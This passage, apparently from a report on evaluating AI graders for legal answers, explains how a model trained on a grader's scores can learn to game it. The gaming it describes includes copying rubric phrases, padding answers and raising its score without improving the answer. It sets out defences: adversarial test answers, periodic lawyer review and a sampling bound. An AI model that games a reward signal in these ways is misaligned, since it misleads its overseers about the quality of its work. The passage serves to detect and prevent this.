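In training, the main concern is a grader that accepts answers lawyers would reject, because the model is rewarded for producing more of them. Wrongly strict marks can also teach bad habits, such as copying phrases a rubric is likely to contain. Researchers should therefore report the rate of false acceptances separately from overall agreement. When LEGIT's grader disagreed with lawyers, for example, it usually accepted what they rejected, and lawyers did not mark the answers of the model trained on its scores.

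Before a grader is used to train a model, lawyers and researchers can try to fool it with answers that state opposite conclusions, use the right terms in meaningless sentences, or bury one correct point in pages of irrelevant law. These answers should not count toward the ordinary agreement figure, because no client would receive such a mix, but each one that earns a high score points to a fault the model might learn to exploit.

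During training, lawyers can mark new answers at regular intervals, especially those with the highest rewards. If the grader's scores keep rising and the lawyers' do not, the model is probably learning to raise its score without improving its answers. A second grader from another developer costs less than lawyers, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. In the study of freedom-of-expression cases, graders from three developers agreed more with one another on comprehensiveness than the students did with one another.

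The lawyers also have to review a large enough sample. If they find no wrongly rewarded answers among n chosen at random, the true share could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95 percent confidence. For 100 answers, that is 3 percent. In the hypothetical example, the feature appeared in 3 percent of answers after five rounds of training and in more than half after ten.
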